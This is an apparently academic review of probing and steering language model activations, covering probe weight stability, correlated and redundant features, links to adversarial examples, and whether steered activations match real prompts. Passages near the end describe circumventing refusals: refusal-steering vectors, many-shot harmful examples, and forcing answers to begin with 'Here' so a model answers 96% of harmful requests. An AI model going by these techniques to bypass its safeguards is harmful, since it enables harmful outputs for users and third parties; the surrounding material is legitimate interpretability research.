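A weight vector that depends on cancelling noise should also depend heavily on the training sample. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured this in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Then they copied activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the end of the answer-only prompt. They labelled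 a copied activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

They trained 150 linear probes to tell recovering activations from failed ones, one for each task at each of three late layers in each model. At the layers they focused on, the probes ranked a recovering activation above a failed one about 84% of the time in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen. They trained each probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the questions, and compared the five versions.

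For the two versions of each probe that agreed least, the median cosine between the weight vectors was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, or angles of about 35 and 33 degrees. The median cosine was 0.99, or about 8 degrees, for both the activation patterns and the mean differences. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree even less.

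The weights also pointed far from the patterns, with a median cosine of 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen (angles of more than 70 degrees), whereas the patterns and mean differences were almost identical. A step along the gradient of a typical probe in this study would therefore move the activation mostly in directions where the two classes hardly differ.

A direction can be stable without being one the model uses. Mehrafarin and Konstas also rotated the direct prompt's activation towards a direction built from the recovering and failed activations for the same question. This raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%, although they needed the correct answers to build the directions. When they used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, which is presumably very stable, accuracy stayed at 46%.

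A direction can also separate two classes well but have little effect on the model's behavior when used to steer it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to change which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed, such as whether to write in the past or the present tense. The direction that best separated the cases, computed from class means, raised the success score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and led to refusals and repetition. The average of four probes' weight vectors, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 0.530. No single probe accounted for the gain. Averaging may have helped by keeping what the probes shared and cancelling what was specific to each.

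### Properties that go together

A probe can pick up a correlated property, such as the number of a nearby noun, even when it could reach perfect accuracy without that property.

Suppose h₁ encodes the grammatical number of the subject and h₂ that of a nearby noun. The training data contain two activations with plural subjects, (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with singular subjects, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of h₁ always gives the right label, while the sign of h₂ does so only half the time. The weights (1, 0) classify all four activations correctly, but two of them are only 1 from the boundary. The weights (1, 1) also classify all four correctly, and every activation is 1.41 from the boundary. A probe trained to maximise the smallest distance, called the margin, will therefore learn (1, 1), and a step along its gradient will change h₁ and h₂ equally.

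Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this for linear probes that maximise the margin. They assume that the two properties occupy separate coordinates and that the target property's coordinates alone are enough for perfect accuracy. If the other property's coordinates also separate the classes among the activations nearest the boundary, giving those coordinates some weight always increases the margin. Ordinary training with a cross-entropy loss approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if it continues long enough.

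Their experiments tested erasure with INLP, which repeatedly projects out a probe's direction. The classifiers were first trained on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so it could not help them predict labels. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". Erasing negation should have left this classifier's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for INLP. On two tweet datasets, where the unwanted properties were the author's gender and race, such correlation brought accuracy below 60%.

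Someone who used INLP to find out whether the classifier relied on negation would have wrongly concluded that it did. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, stopping early made a classifier sensitive to sentence length, which it had previously ignored.

Canby and colleagues reply that researchers had shown such failures only for linear erasure, and that methods for changing a property may behave differently. One difference is that INLP repeats its projection many times, so errors accumulate, while a gradient attack usually makes one limited change. Kumar and colleagues also tested a method that trains a network and a probe against each other, but it too was meant to erase a property.

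The reply is fair as far as the experiments go, but it doesn't affect the proof, which concerns the probe's weights before anyone uses them for an edit. If the weights combine two properties, a step along them changes both. Gradient attacks have low selectivity in BERT's last layer, which fits this explanation. But the same attacks are highly selective in GPT-2 and Pythia, which suggests that Kumar and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways.

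The model may have the same weakness as the probe. Kumar and colleagues prove that the classifier that performs the main task can also come to rely on a correlated property it doesn't need. If BERT partly uses the nearby noun to choose a verb, an edit that changes both nouns may match BERT's own computation quite well, but it would still be wrong to attribute the whole effect to the subject.

### Copies that the probe ignores

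Correlated properties can make a model seem to use a property it doesn't, while redundancy can make it seem not to use one it does. Redundancy probably explains why the question-answering model barely responded to edits of its syntactic representations.

If an activation contains two exact copies of the same number, a penalty on large weights makes a linear probe weight them equally. The gradient then changes both copies, so the redundancy does no harm.

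This is more of a problem if one copy is noisier. Suppose the noise in the two copies is independent, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The best linear probe then gives the cleaner copy four times the weight of the noisier one. A gradient step that raises the probe's score by the full difference between the classes moves the cleaner copy by 2.35 and the noisier one by 0.59, when both should move by 2. If the later layers read the noisier copy, they receive less than a third of the intended change.

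Tucker and colleagues found the same redundancy in BERT without fine-tuning as in the question-answering model. They estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information for the two halves of an activation, and 2.7 for the whole. These estimates don't show which half the later layers use, or whether they use both.

If they read both copies, an edit to one can fail even though the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a house that burns down after both a grease fire and a lightning strike. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, but that one could still have contributed to the fire. To test for this, a researcher has to change the copies together as well as separately.

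Tucker and colleagues' dropout probes are meant to produce edits that change redundant copies of the same information together. In the question-answering model, a wide range of dropout rates gave similar benefits. The highest rates worked less well when activations were edited until the probe's loss was very low, perhaps because the edited activations no longer resembled normal ones.

Dropout helps less, and less consistently, outside language models. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) edited a small image classifier's activations to convey whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. With linear probes, this raised accuracy over ten categories from about 51% to 53% without dropout and to 54% with it. They also trained simulated cars to cross a junction, hid nearby traffic from one car's sensors, and used a probe to put the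 missing information into its activations. Dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference in this experiment, possibly because the cars' networks had less redundancy.

A linear probe with dropout can also miss a copy of the information that only a nonlinear probe can read. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing a concept's linear directions from an image model could leave information about the concept in the covariance between coordinates, where a quadratic probe could still recover it.

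### Which remedy helps with which problem?

The table uses small examples to show how the remedies interact. It lists the direction of the desired change and the directions given by a plain probe, a probe trained with 40% dropout on its inputs, and the difference between class means. The probes are linear and fitted by least squares, and the two classes are equally common. In the last row, e is independent noise with variance 0.25, and c is another property, also +1 or −1, that equals y 90% of the time.

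| Activation | Desired change | Plain probe | Dropout probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise: (y + n, n) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Two copies: (y, y) | (1, 1) | may be (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Correlated property: (y + e, c) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.56) | (1, 0.84) | (1, 0.80) |

In these examples, the mean difference solves both the noise and redundancy problems. The activation pattern, Cov(h)w, does too, and it includes a copy even when the probe ignores it. For example, if the weights are (0, 1) and the copies are exact, the pattern is (1, 1). Dropout solves the redundancy problem but only reduces the noise problem. It reduces it because a coordinate that cancels noise is useless whenever dropout removes the coordinate that contains the signal.

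Both remedies make the problem of correlated properties worse. The difference between the average plural and singular activations includes everything that tends to accompany a plural subject. Dropout leads the probe to use the correlated property as a backup when its main source of information is hidden.

Researchers can correct for correlated properties by training on balanced data, like the sentences that Canby and colleagues used for their validation probes. If c and y are independent in the training examples, all three methods give (1, 0) in the last row. Another option is to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the target property. Balancing doesn't help with the first row, because n is already independent of y, so it makes sense to balance the data first and then use the mean difference or dropout.

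Perfect balance is often impossible, so it is worth checking the probe before using its gradient. Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" based on the examples in which the two properties disagree with their usual pairing:

ψ = |1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy)|

Both accuracies are measured on those examples, and the other property is held constant in the clean probe's training data. If the probe is right 60% of the time and the clean probe 90%, the score is 0.33. A score near zero is reassuring about the property tested, but it does not measure noise or redundancy.

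With a nonlinear probe, one can multiply the gradient by Cov(h) at every step, which is the same as measuring distance in standard deviations. This may bring the edit closer to what the model uses, but Haufe and colleagues' theorem covers only linear models, so that has to be tested on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* gives some evidence that it could. Choosing features by both the probe's weights and the features' activation statistics changed 17.6% of the model's outputs, nearly three times as many as choosing them by the weights alone.

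## How far do these perturbations resemble adversarial examples?

Researchers can construct both adversarial examples and perturbations that flip a probe's label by following the gradient of a fixed classifier to a limited change that produces a different label. An adversarial example shows an error in the model itself, but a flipped probe label only shows how the probe responds, so the researcher still has to test whether the perturbation affects the model too.

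### From pixels to activations

Szegedy and colleagues stated the original problem in 2013 as a search for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. If x is an activation and f is a probe, solving the same problem gives the smallest perturbation that changes the probe's predicted label, except that the last condition no longer applies because activations have no fixed range.

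"Intriguing properties of neural networks" came close to perturbing the features that a probe reads. One of its targets was a car detector trained on the last-layer features of a fixed network, which makes it a probe, but the perturbations changed the image's pixels rather than the features. The paper also describes perturbing the outputs of hidden layers and using the results as extra training data for the layers above. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard penalty on its weights. In early tests, perturbing higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the input.

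Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in small "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made a digit classifier with two hidden layers misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simpler explanation that requires only a linear classifier. If the input has n coordinates and the weights have an average absolute value of m, an FGSM step shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. This shift grows with n, although no coordinate moves by more than ε. With random signs and weights of similar size, the typical shift is only about εm√n, so FGSM's signs are about √n times as effective.

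This argument applies equally to pixels and activations. For a digit image with 784 pixels, √n is 28, and for a BERT activation with 768 numbers it is 27.7. A linear probe on BERT is therefore about as susceptible to this effect as the digit classifiers in the early experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, so one perturbation can work on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) confirmed this for deep networks by finding single changes that fool a classifier on most natural images. For a linear probe with two classes, the best direction for flipping the label is the same for every activation, so flipping the label on thousands of sentences with one direction is no evidence that the model uses that direction.

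Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear explanation, as Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries that tilt close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and concluded that this refutes the explanation's basic assumption. These objections matter for nonlinear probes, but the formula ε‖w‖₁ is exact for a linear probe.

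### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Adversarial example | Perturbation from a probe's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input, such as an image | A hidden activation |
| Whose gradient the search follows | The model's | The probe's |
| What "small" means | People don't notice the change, or it doesn't alter what they see | There is no natural standard, so researchers choose a limit by its effects |
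| Could an input cause it? | Yes, the altered image is an input | Not necessarily |
| What counts as success | The model gives a wrong label | The probe's label changes and the model's behaviour changes to match |

The second row is the most important. Freiesleben gives the example of someone who gets a loan by listing two more pets than she has. This tricks the bank's model, but it also shows that the model takes the number of pets into account. An attack that follows the model's own gradient always reveals something about the model, but an attack on a probe may not.

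People can look at an altered photograph of a dog and confirm that the label "ostrich" is wrong, but they can't check the label "plural" by looking at an altered activation. The original sentence still has a singular subject, but the researcher wants to know what the edited activation represents, and the edit may have changed that. The closest thing to a correct label is how the later layers treat the activation, so checking whether the probe was fooled requires the rest of the model.

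The lack of a natural standard for size also matters in practice. If a probe's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine between w and sign(w), the direction of an FGSM step, is √(2/π), or about 0.80. About 36% of the perturbation's squared length is then at right angles to w and has no effect on the probe's logit. This part of the perturbation is harmless in an image as long as nobody sees it, but in an activation all of it reaches the later layers, which may help explain the low selectivity of these attacks in BERT's last layer.

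### Is it a guided search among valid interpretations?

Tucker and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance to adversarial attacks but preferred to describe their method as "guided search in a latent space". They gave three reasons. First, adversarial attacks aim for an incorrect output, while their method was meant to change the outputs of the probe and the model together. Second, their sentences were ambiguous, so each edit moved the activation towards one of several "valid interpretations". Third, an edit that changed only the probe's output would still be informative, because it would show that the probe and the model rely on different information.

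The second reason has some force. Freiesleben compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have led to a different decision, such as a salary €5,000 higher. Both can come from the same optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λd′(f(x′), y)

The first term measures how far the new input x′ is from the original x, the second measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them. Freiesleben argues that two requirements separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example must be misclassified, and a counterfactual explanation must be as close to the original input as possible. Tucker and colleagues' edits do not meet the first requirement when both parses of a sentence are correct, because neither parse is then a misclassification.

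These perturbations don't clearly qualify as counterfactuals either. Tucker and colleagues call an edited activation "counterfactual" because it is meant to be what the activation would have been if the features the probe uses had been different. But their search doesn't penalize distance from the original activation, so it may end far from the nearest activation with the new parse.

The more serious problem is that a grammatical target parse doesn't guarantee that the perturbed activation still represents a sentence. The optimiser uses only the probe's loss, which doesn't measure whether the activation represents a sentence or whether the model's output changes as the researchers intend. The optimiser will therefore raise a value in the activation far above its usual range if that is the quickest way to make the probe output the plural parse.

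The original edits barely changed the question-answering model's outputs. Edits made with dropout probes changed them more, although the target parses were equally valid.

Browne and Swift (2020) take a similar view in *Semantics and explanation*. They consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and attribute the apparent difference to the meaning of what changes. A higher salary means something to the applicant, unlike a pattern of pixel changes. With activations, the experiment is supposed to establish whether the change has a meaning, so we can't defend the method by assuming that it does.

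The third reason is right and doesn't depend on the other two. An edit that makes the probe predict the wrong label fails as an intervention on the model, but it is still useful for testing the probe.

### Four possible outcomes

| Probe's label | Model's output | What it supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The model uses something that the probe also uses | The edit changed a correlated property or did general damage |
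| Changes | Stays the same | The edit fooled the probe, or the model doesn't use the property | The model uses another copy, later layers restored the original, or the model was too certain to move |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model uses something that the probe misses | The edit changed an unrelated property or did general damage |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither responds to this change | The edit was too small, or the search failed |

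The first outcome requires the output to change in a way that matches the new label. If an edit towards "plural" makes BERT fill the gap with "of", that is evidence that the edit damaged the representation, not that BERT now treats the subject as plural.

Researchers usually see only the first two outcomes, because they stop searching once the probe's label has changed. Tucker and colleagues say in a footnote that they didn't study edits that change only the model, and suggest it as future work. One way to build such an edit is to take the gradient g of the model's preference for "lock" over "locks" and remove the part that affects the probe:

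g′ = g − (g · w / ‖w‖²)w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and g = (5, 0), then g′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of g′ and w is zero, so a step along g′ leaves a linear probe's logit unchanged. The step still raises the model's preference for "lock", at 64% of the rate of a step along g with the same multiplier. When the vectors have 768 components, g and w may be nearly perpendicular, in which case almost the whole effect remains.

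This makes the third outcome easy to produce, so it is weak evidence against the probe. A verb can change for many reasons unrelated to how the model represents the subject. A better measure would be the share of the model's response that disappears after removing the probe's direction from g. If that share is large, the probe has found much of what the model uses for this choice, at least for small changes.

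### How much can one activation control?

The third outcome is even easier to produce when the size of the change is unlimited. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much of a language model's output someone can control by changing its activations. Fort used Adam to change the vectors for the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, just after the model had converted them to activations, so that the model would continue with a chosen sequence.

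In one example, the prompt was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's activation made the model output "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem about death.

In the main experiments, both the text and the desired continuation were random tokens. For each number of changed positions, a, Fort found the target length at which the model still produced half of the tokens correctly. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this length was 124 tokens for one position, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight. The relationship is roughly linear:

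t_max = κa

The slope κ is about 119 in these runs, or 128 including runs that changed only some of the coordinates. On average, half of the tokens are wrong in an output about 119 tokens long, so full control covers a shorter sequence than the 119 or so tokens that Fort describes as determined exactly.

Fort explains the slope by counting bits. An activation has d numbers of p bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for each bit of output, then

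κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

For Pythia-1.4B, d is 2,048, p is 16 and log₂V is about 15.6, so χ is about 16. χ ranged from 15 to 25 across five Pythia models and reached 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. This is a threefold variation, though Fort emphasises how stable χ is given that the models' sizes differ by a factor of more than 80. Pythia-2.8B also had a smaller slope than Pythia-1.4B despite its wider activations. Activation width therefore gives only a rough prediction of how much an activation can control.

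Replacing tokens gives much less control than changing activations. In Pythia-70M, Fort needed to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token, whereas changing one activation could control about 24. Most of this gap arises because an activation in that model has 8,192 bits and a token has fewer than 16. Per bit, tokens were more effective, needing about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for activations. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens and not on arbitrary activation vectors. The gap in control may also be smaller than measured, because Fort chose replacement tokens one position at a time and may have missed better combinations.

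Unlike probe-based edits, Fort's attacks followed the gradient of the model's own output and had no limit on the size of the change. In the "turtle" example, one coordinate moved by more than 8, whereas Davies and colleagues limited the change in each coordinate to 0.1, although the scales of different models aren't directly comparable. Fort's results show that a suitably chosen activation can make a model output almost anything, including random tokens that no ordinary text would lead to, but they don't show that a probe's gradient can control a model.

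A changed output is therefore weak evidence when the search for the perturbation had access to that output, as with HDMI. Using a probe's gradient avoids this problem, but choosing between "lock" and "locks" takes only one bit. A perturbation could easily cause the right choice by accident, but it is very unlikely to produce a particular sequence of 100 tokens that way.

### Bugs or features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a perturbation can fool a classifier by changing a real feature of the input. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier with ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard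 image datasets contain many of these features, that people don't notice them, and that classifiers rely on them because training rewards only accuracy.

Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
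4. Train a new classifier only on such images, and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The alterations must have contained information that really predicts the class, because the new classifier should have learned nothing useful from meaningless quirks of the first one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it labelled 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the new classes were random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on normal images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, the original class determined the new one, so every dog received the same wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though a classifier that learned from the visible dogs would mislabel dogs in the test.

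Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that this accounts for every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who built perturbations that don't transfer to other classifiers and found that a new classifier can't learn from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, and measured how common each kind of perturbation is. They trained four more networks in the same way from different starting weights, measured how much each attack changed the networks' average output, and divided that change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack shifts the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means that it exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an "adversarial bug".

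The share of successful attacks on an ordinary network that scored below 0.1 fell sharply as the allowed perturbation grew. It was 39.6% when each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of its range, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small attacks often exploited one network's quirks, while larger ones nearly always changed features that the other networks used too.

Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small but predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

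Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Raising each of them by only 0.1 raises the target by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence that such training reduces superposition, and they could not test whether more superposition increases vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is sufficient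 for vulnerability, but does not conclude that it is necessary.

### What this implies for probes

Activations can contain brittle but informative features too. Suppose that for plural subjects h₁ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while h₂ has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For singular subjects the means are −1 and −0.1. Individually, h₁ and h₂ predict the label equally well. If their noise is independent, the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, 10), because h₂ varies so little. From a typical singular activation, (−1, −0.1), the shortest step to the probe's boundary is about (0.02, 0.20). This moves h₂ almost to its typical plural value and leaves h₁ nearly unchanged.

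We can't tell from a perturbation's small size whether it changes information the model uses. The step here is only a tenth of the distance between the class means, which makes it look adversarial by the usual standard, but it changes h₂, which carries information about grammatical number that the later layers may use. If those layers weight h₁ and h₂ as the probe does, the verb will probably change, but it won't if they use only h₁.

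Ilyas and colleagues' theory also suggests a remedy. They study two classes with normal distributions that share a covariance matrix V, as in the derivation of w = V⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Training a classifier to withstand small attacks leaves the class means it learns unchanged, but in their analysis it replaces V with

V_r = V/2 + I/λ + √(V/λ + V²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacks get stronger. In the example, V has variances of 1 and 0.01. If 1/λ is 0.25, they become 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights change from (1, 10) to roughly (0.69, 0.33). The angle between the weights and the difference in class means falls from 79 to 20 degrees. Training a probe against attacks on its activations might therefore give a gradient that is closer to the mean difference. It wouldn't remove a correlated property from that difference, and whether it improves interventions on real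 models still has to be tested.

### Telling a meaningful edit from a fooled probe

A validation probe plays the same role as the extra networks in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, and it can rely on the same brittle feature as the first probe, just as image classifiers do. If the probes are linear, the second one needs to be trained on separate data, because new starting weights aren't enough to make it independent. With a penalty on large weights, training has a single best solution, so the same data will give the same probe.

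The results for small attacks also suggest that the smallest edit that flips a label isn't the safest choice, because it may be the most specific to a single probe. Larger edits tend to be less selective, so researchers should report results for a range of sizes.

Crawford and colleagues describe another sign of a quirk. After random flips, crops and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their new label 95% of the time, but images with perturbations designed not to transfer returned to their original label 86% of the time. The equivalent test for an activation would be to add a little noise after the edit and check the label again. This could reveal fragile edits when the probe is nonlinear. It would be nearly useless for a linear probe, because a little random noise hardly changes the probe's logit, wherever the activation is.

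The model's behaviour gives more direct evidence, provided the researcher predicts it in advance. If a perturbation makes the subject plural, the model should favour "have" over "has", "were" over "was" and "lock" over "locks", without changing the tense. A more specific prediction, such as a set of legal moves in Othello, is less likely to be met by accident.

A random change of the same size tests whether the edit merely damaged the activations. For an FGSM edit, one can keep the size of every coordinate's change and choose the signs at random, which preserves both the largest change and the total length. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) show in *APEX* why this comparison is necessary. They added random noise to the hidden activations of image classifiers and recorded the predicted class over many runs. With a small amount of noise, a typical picture of a horse kept its label, while the label of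 an unusual one soon changed to "bird" or "airplane".

In another experiment, they removed all the images of one class from the training data and gave its label to half of the images of a second class, so that two labels applied to the same kind of picture. As the noise in the activations increased, predictions moved steadily from the second class to the first. Random noise can therefore switch a prediction to the most plausible alternative, which looks like the effect of a meaningful edit. "Lock" is the most plausible alternative to "locks", so a change of verb is weak evidence of a meaningful edit unless random edits cause it much less often.

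Very large noise has a different effect. Ren and colleagues prove, for networks with ReLU units and noise after every layer, that the last activation has the form

σv + r

where σ is the strength of the noise, v depends on the noise and the network's weights but not on the input, and r stays within a fixed bound. As σ grows, the first term dominates and the prediction no longer depends on the image. The predictions don't become uniform, because each model settles into its own distribution over the classes. An edit to one layer of a language model is a different situation, but the same danger exists. If random changes of a given size already make the output independent of the sentence, a probe-based edit of that size can't tell us much about how the model processes the sentence.

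Random changes are a limited control because they rarely flip the probe's label. They test for general damage but not for the effects of optimising against a classifier. A useful second control would be to train another probe on randomly shuffled labels, follow its gradient until its label flips, and scale the resulting edit to the same length as the real one. If this edit changes the verb as often as the real one does, the property itself isn't responsible.

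Finally, a meaningful edit should affect later computation in the network. A probe at the next layer is a weak test of this, at least in a transformer, because each layer adds its results to the existing vector. The perturbation is therefore still present in the sum even if no part of the network has used it, and a probe with similar weights will still output "plural". Probes at later words are more informative because the researcher didn't edit the activations there, so a change means that attention has carried some effect of the edit to a new position. Giulianelli and colleagues found similar evidence in an LSTM, where the improvement appeared at later words and in gates that they hadn't edited.

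## Can a perturbed activation be one the model would produce from a real input?

A perturbed activation almost never exactly matches one that a real input would produce, but few experiments need an exact match. It matters more whether the later layers process the perturbed activation as they process activations from real inputs.

The probe and the network both learned only from natural activations, so training does little to determine how either responds to other activations. Suppose one coordinate of h is zero for every real input. The training gradient for the probe's weight on that coordinate is then always zero, so without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps its random starting value. If the probe's final weights are (3, 4, 5) and the third belongs to the unused coordinate, half of the squared length of a gradient step on h lies along that coordinate. The later layers' weights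 on it may be just as arbitrary, and they could be the reason the verb changes after this step. Real activations are less extreme than this example, but they vary much less in some directions than in others.

### A proof about steered activations

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether each steered activation could also come from some prompt without steering. They treat a language model as a function from prompts to activations, which is surjective if every possible activation has a prompt that produces it.

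In their definition, steering acts at every position i of one layer:

r̃ᵢ = F(earlier steered activations, sᵢ) + λv

F is the model's ordinary computation up to that layer, sᵢ is the current token, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. They compare a steered prompt with a different, unsteered prompt and prove three results:

- If v is random, the probability that an activation from the steered prompt equals one from the other prompt is zero.
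- This is also true if v is the difference between average activations for two sets of prompts, the usual recipe for a steering vector.
- If someone chooses v to make the two activations match at one position, they almost surely differ at the next.

The probabilities are over the network's random initial weights. The squared distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one choice of weights for which the activations differ, and they construct one for each case. They rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the argument to trained models.

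The proof applies only to smooth activation functions such as GELU, not to ReLU. The second result also assumes that the prompts used to compute v vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models' prompts usually begin with the same template tokens, which violates the last condition as written. This may not matter much, because where the proof most clearly uses this condition, it only has to rule out the case where every prompt in each of the two sets ends in that set's own fixed token.

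Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would produce steered activations in three small chat models. They steered with one vector that controls refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona. Their main tool, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead accepted the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt.

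SipIt searches only prompts of the original length, so a further experiment put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without examples.

Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different activations. The paper sometimes makes the stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but its theorems don't show this and one of its experiments suggests otherwise. In that experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered 96% of harmful requests when made to begin its answer with "Here", compared with 16% normally and 98% under steering.

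### Why an exact match is too strict

Vocabularies and prompt lengths are finite, so a model has finitely many natural activations at each layer, while the possible activations form a continuum. If we move from h along a straight line, each natural activation on that line is at a single distance from h, so only finitely many step sizes can reach a natural activation. A step size chosen at random from a continuous range will almost surely not be one of them.

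Nearly every edit, whether it follows a probe's gradient or adds a steering vector, gives an activation the model wouldn't produce from a real input. This is true of very small edits as well as large ones, so checking for it can't separate harmless edits from damaging ones.

Computers also round numbers, which complicates the counting. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so there are 2^32,768 possible activations. A token from this model's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 2,000 tokens than possible activations, and some of those prompts must produce the same activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding, but their experiments gave similar results on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights.

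They leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) addresses a related question by bounding the distance between an attention module's output under steering and its output under a prompt. The bound depends on the query, the vector that determines which positions the module attends to. It is zero for a certain set of queries and grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from that set. Steering can therefore closely resemble prompting in some contexts without matching it exactly.

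### Directions in which small changes matter most

Distance alone may be a poor guide, because a model can be much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this sensitivity for steering vectors built from differences between average activations. Their loss L is the cross-entropy for a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and they study the "steering Hessian" H, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector v.

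This matrix has roughly 4,000 rows and columns, so they estimate only some of its eigenvectors, using gradients at two nearby points:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + 0.01u) − ∇L(v − 0.01u)] / 0.02

Here u is the direction being tested. The "sharp" directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring signs. Across three models, four behaviours and three layers for each, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one found. These ratios depend on how long the estimation runs, and in one case more iterations raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488.

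Azizi and colleagues attribute anti-steering, in which a vector pushes behaviour the wrong way, to sharp directions. When they steered with only the part of v in the 15 sharpest directions, the models favoured the opposite behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, which weakens this evidence. The sharp part also makes up only 1% to 5% of v's squared length, and they rescaled it to v's full length, making it about 4 to 10 times longer than it is within v.

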